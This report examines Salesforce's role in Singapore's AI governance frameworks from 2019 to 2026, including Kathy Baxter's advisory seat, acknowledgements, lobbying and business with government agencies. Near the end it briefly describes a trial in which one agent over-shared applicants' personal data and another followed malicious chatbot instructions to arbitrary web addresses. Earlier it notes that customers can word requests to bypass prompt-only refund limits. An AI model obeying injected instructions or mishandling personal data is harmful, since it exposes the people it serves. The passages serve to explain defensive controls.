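Kathy Baxter of Salesforce does not appear to have been a founding member of Singapore's advisory council on ethical AI and data. Marketing-Interactive's *SG Advisory Council formed to create ethical AI and data guidelines* lists employers including DBS and Temasek, but not Salesforce. The earliest dated evidence of her membership is EqualAI's *Kathy Baxter, Principal Architect of Ethical AI Practice for Salesforce*, a July 2022 notice that she was joining the US non-profit's board. Salesforce's biography of her still listed the council seat in November 2024. It is unclear when she joined the council or whether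 she is still a member.

The PDPC credits the council with advice on the 2019 and 2020 frameworks. If Baxter joined later, she did not contribute to either as a council member. IMDA does not list the council among the contributors to its 2026 framework for AI agents. Her seat shows that the government wanted her advice, but no public document connects her to a particular passage in any framework.

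### The frameworks of 2019 and 2020

PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework*, released at Davos on 23 January 2019, has two principles: decisions made with AI should be explainable, transparent and fair, and human interests should come first when AI is used. It also gives practical advice on internal governance, the human role in decisions, data and model management, and communication with customers. For example, a bank that used AI to assess loans would name the staff responsible, decide when a person should review a decision, check the training data for bias and tell applicants about the AI.

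The second edition, PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), kept this structure and added examples from industry. It also advised companies deciding how closely a person should supervise the system to consider whether a harm could be reversed. The PDPC published a self-assessment guide and case studies alongside it.

Both editions exclude organisations deploying updated off-the-shelf software packages that "happen to now incorporate AI". This would have covered many of Salesforce's customers, such as a company whose sales software gained a lead-scoring feature in an update. The exclusion was convenient for software vendors because their customers had one less reason to question a new feature.

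There is no evidence that Salesforce asked for the exclusion. The 2020 edition acknowledges "valuable feedback" from Salesforce and 37 other contributors, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and several banks. But the exclusion was already in the 2019 edition, which the PDPC had put out for consultation, so Salesforce's feedback probably came afterwards.

### The generative AI framework of 2024

IMDA and the Foundation released a draft framework for generative AI on 16 January 2024 and took comments until 15 March, according to Morgan Lewis' *Singapore Expands Its AI Governance Approach to Include Generative AI* (2024). Heng Swee Keat, then deputy prime minister, launched the final version on 30 May (The Nation's *S'pore launches new governance framework for generative AI*).

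It has nine dimensions, and the first six mainly concern the companies that make and deploy AI systems:

- **Accountability:** divide responsibility among the companies involved.
- **Data:** use good-quality training data and handle personal and copyrighted material properly.
- **Trusted development and deployment:** follow safety practices and disclose them.
- **Incident reporting:** report failures and learn from them.
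- **Testing and assurance:** use outside testers and common standards.
- **Security:** protect against new kinds of attack on AI models.

The other three need more action from governments and the wider industry. The AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* lists them as content provenance (showing where content came from), safety and alignment research, and AI for the public good, which includes training workers and widening access.

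Salesforce was closer to this text than to the earlier ones because it sat on the Governing Committee of the organisation that co-wrote it, but that is not evidence that Salesforce drafted or approved any of the wording. Aicadium's role is easier to document, because AI Verify Foundation's *Model AI Governance Framework for Generative AI* (2024) cites a discussion paper that Aicadium, another original premier member, published with IMDA and the Foundation.

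### The framework for AI agents

Josephine Teo announced IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) at Davos on 22 January 2026, and IMDA asked companies for comments and case studies. Version 1.5 followed on 20 May, with a further update on 5 June. Unlike the 2020 framework, version 1.5 explicitly covers organisations that use agents from an outside vendor.

The framework has four parts. Organisations should assess the risks and limit what an agent can do before they build or buy it, make specific people accountable for it, use technical controls and tests, and give users the information and training to use it responsibly.

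Suppose a software company builds an agent that answers complaints and issues refunds, and a shoe retailer deploys it. The framework mainly addresses the deployer and has no separate checklist for each company, so the split in the table is partly an interpretation.

| | Company that builds the agent | Company that deploys it |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Limit the agent to the tools it needs, such as order lookup and refunds | Decide which records it can see and how much it can refund |
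| Human approval | Make the agent stop and ask before a large refund | Set the threshold and train the staff who approve requests |
| Testing | Check that the agent uses the right tools, in the right order, with the right inputs | Check that it follows the shop's refund policy and works with its other systems |
| Records | Give the agent its own identity and log its actions | Make a person or department answerable for it and monitor the logs |
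| Disclosure | Tell the retailer what the agent can do and how it handles data | Tell customers that they are dealing with an AI agent and how to reach a person |

If the builder sets the refund limit only in the agent's instructions, a customer might word a request in a way that gets around it. IMDA therefore prefers controls outside the language model. If the refund tool itself rejects anything above S$100, a request for S$500 will fail whatever the customer types.

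IMDA lists payments among the irreversible actions for which a company should consider requiring human approval. It also describes arrangements in which only payments above a set amount need approval, so the retailer could let the agent handle small refunds alone. But this threshold would not limit the total loss. If a fault or a scam triggered 500 refunds of S$100 overnight, the retailer would lose S$50,000 without its staff being asked to approve any of them. A rate limit, which IMDA recommends to prevent excessive use of a tool, would stop the refunds much sooner.

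Human approval can also become a formality. Staff who see hundreds of sensible requests may stop reading them, so IMDA suggests tracking how often they reject a request and how long they take. But a low rejection rate could instead mean that the agent is doing its job well. The retailer could find out which by having a second person review a sample of the requests.

If the retailer has several agents, they can also conflict. IMDA gives the example of a customer-support agent that offers refunds to settle complaints quickly while a revenue-protection agent blocks refunds above a threshold. A customer could then be promised a refund that never arrives. Each agent might pass its own tests, so IMDA recommends testing them together as well.

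Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. The retailer would probably have to remedy the mistake for the customer even if the builder's software had caused it. Whether the retailer could recover the cost from the builder would depend largely on their contract.

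IMDA advises deployers to settle security, performance and data protection terms in such contracts, and to ask vendors for activity logs and details of how they handle data. A small shop with a standard subscription probably cannot negotiate for all this the way a large bank can. As a fallback, IMDA suggests restricting the agent's access to sensitive data or finding another solution.

### Salesforce's positions and the final wording

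IMDA thanks Salesforce in version 1.5 as one of the organisations that shared "feedback and real-world experiences". It also thanks five of the other seven companies with premier membership: Amazon Web Services, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Resaro. None of the 14 case studies from outside IMDA is about Salesforce. Workday, another business-software company, contributed one on how its human-resources agents tell users what they can and cannot do.

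Salesforce does not appear to have published its comments on this or any earlier Singapore framework. It has stated its general views in the German parliament's lobby register, where it supports regulation that distinguishes between uses of AI according to risk. It also calls for reliable testing of autonomous agents, clear communication about AI interactions and responsibilities, clear rules on data, and training for workers who manage agents.

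IMDA's framework contains all of these ideas. But they are common in AI policy, and Salesforce wrote the statement for a German audience, so the overlap is weak evidence of influence in Singapore.

Between versions 1.0 and 1.5, IMDA began to distinguish companies that provide a platform for agents from those that build a particular agent or application. This could help Salesforce argue that some mistakes are the customer's responsibility, because its customers can build their own agents on Agentforce.

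However, the same revision added reliance on third-party agents to the list of risk factors. It also included a case study from the drug company MSD, which by default confines agents in a vendor's software to that vendor's systems. Salesforce is unlikely to have asked for either, since it wants its agents to work across a customer's business. More than 60 companies gave feedback on version 1.0, and IMDA does not attribute any of these changes to a particular company.

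IMDA did not necessarily accept the advice of the contributors it acknowledged. The Box Commons, which IMDA also thanks, argued in its *Public Comment on the Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) that the framework lacked a formal system for outside evaluation of agents' behaviour. Version 1.5 still has no such system.

Salesforce is also represented by BSA, a software trade association to which it belongs. BSA (2024) commented on the draft generative AI framework and noted that it was a member of the Foundation. In July 2026, BSA (2026) responded to draft guidelines on the use of personal data in generative AI. It urged the government to "retain" the division of responsibilities between model providers, system providers and deployers, which implies that the government had already adopted it. The question matters to Salesforce, but BSA represents many companies, so its submission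 does not show what Salesforce asked for.

### Business with the government

On 29 May 2024, the day before the generative AI framework was launched, Salesforce announced a programme to help 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in Singapore use data and AI over two years. Salesforce (2024) described it as a collaboration with IMDA and a pledge under the Digital Enterprise Blueprint, a government plan to help companies adopt new technology. The announcement and the launch both took place at Asia Tech x Singapore.

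The programme offered workshops, webinars, free consultations and access to Trailhead, Salesforce's online training platform, which includes courses on the ethical use of data. Reaching 5,000 firms in two years would mean adding about 48 a week, so most participants probably attended a webinar or took an online course. Salesforce's announcement does not mention payments in either direction, and it is unclear how many firms took part.

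The training may well have helped firms without data specialists. It was also good marketing, because a free consultation about a company's data problems is a chance to sell it software. IMDA's involvement presumably made small firms more willing to accept the offer.

Salesforce also has a government customer, Singapore Global Network, a division of the Economic Development Board (EDB), which uses its software to manage relations with about 300,000 members around the world. Salesforce (2026) lists the network among organisations adopting Agentforce 360, but does not describe an agent already in use there. The network is installing Data 360, which combines data from different sources, to prepare for an "agentic future".

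EDB's job is to attract investment, and in 2025 Salesforce committed US$1 billion to its Singapore business through 2030, partly to speed up adoption of Agentforce. EDB says Salesforce also works with Singapore Management University, the Institute of Technical Education and Ngee Ann Polytechnic to train students to use its products.

The government is therefore Salesforce's customer and partner while also writing guidance that affects Salesforce's products. That gives both sides a reason to stay on good terms, but there is no evidence that Salesforce won the network's business through its work on AI governance, and EDB and IMDA are separate agencies.

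### Should vendors help to write the rules?

A vendor that helps write voluntary rules can present itself as responsible without accepting any binding obligation, and it learns early what customers may soon ask for. Salesforce cites its participation in both the Advisory Council and the Foundation in an account of its policy work. Customers might read this as government approval, but neither role provides it.

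Salesforce might steer the rules as well as the Foundation's tests. For AI agents, it would gain most from influencing how responsibility is divided, because that affects who pays when an agent makes a mistake. A small change to a definition could therefore matter more to Salesforce than pages of advice on testing.

Baxter argued to Tech Brew for involving vendors, saying that officials cannot write usable rules without people who build the systems. She said that when she read a draft of the AI risk framework from NIST, a US agency, she concluded that "this thing isn't usable", even for an expert. She told the agency so, became its first fellow from outside academia, working without pay, and found the published version much easier to use. This is her own account of her work, but guidance written by people who will never have to follow it often has the same problem.

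The trade association SIIA (2024) told Singapore that involving many parties in AI regulation is "more likely to result in desirable policy outcomes". SIIA represents software and information companies, so this view is unsurprising.

Better evidence comes from a trial that IMDA describes in the agent framework. Google and three Singapore agencies tested agents that operate a computer much as a person does. One agent filled in applications for social assistance and often included personal details that the forms did not need. Its reasoning logs showed that it sometimes treated these details as relevant or acted as if it had to use everything it had received. In another test, malicious instructions from a chatbot sometimes sent an agent to arbitrary web addresses. Officials would have struggled to learn this from a policy paper, and Google's participation helped make these weaknesses public.

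The case for consulting vendors is therefore strong, but their comments do not need to stay private. BSA and The Box Commons have published theirs. If Salesforce did too, readers could compare its requests with the final text and see whether it mostly offered technical knowledge or tried to shift responsibility to its customers.
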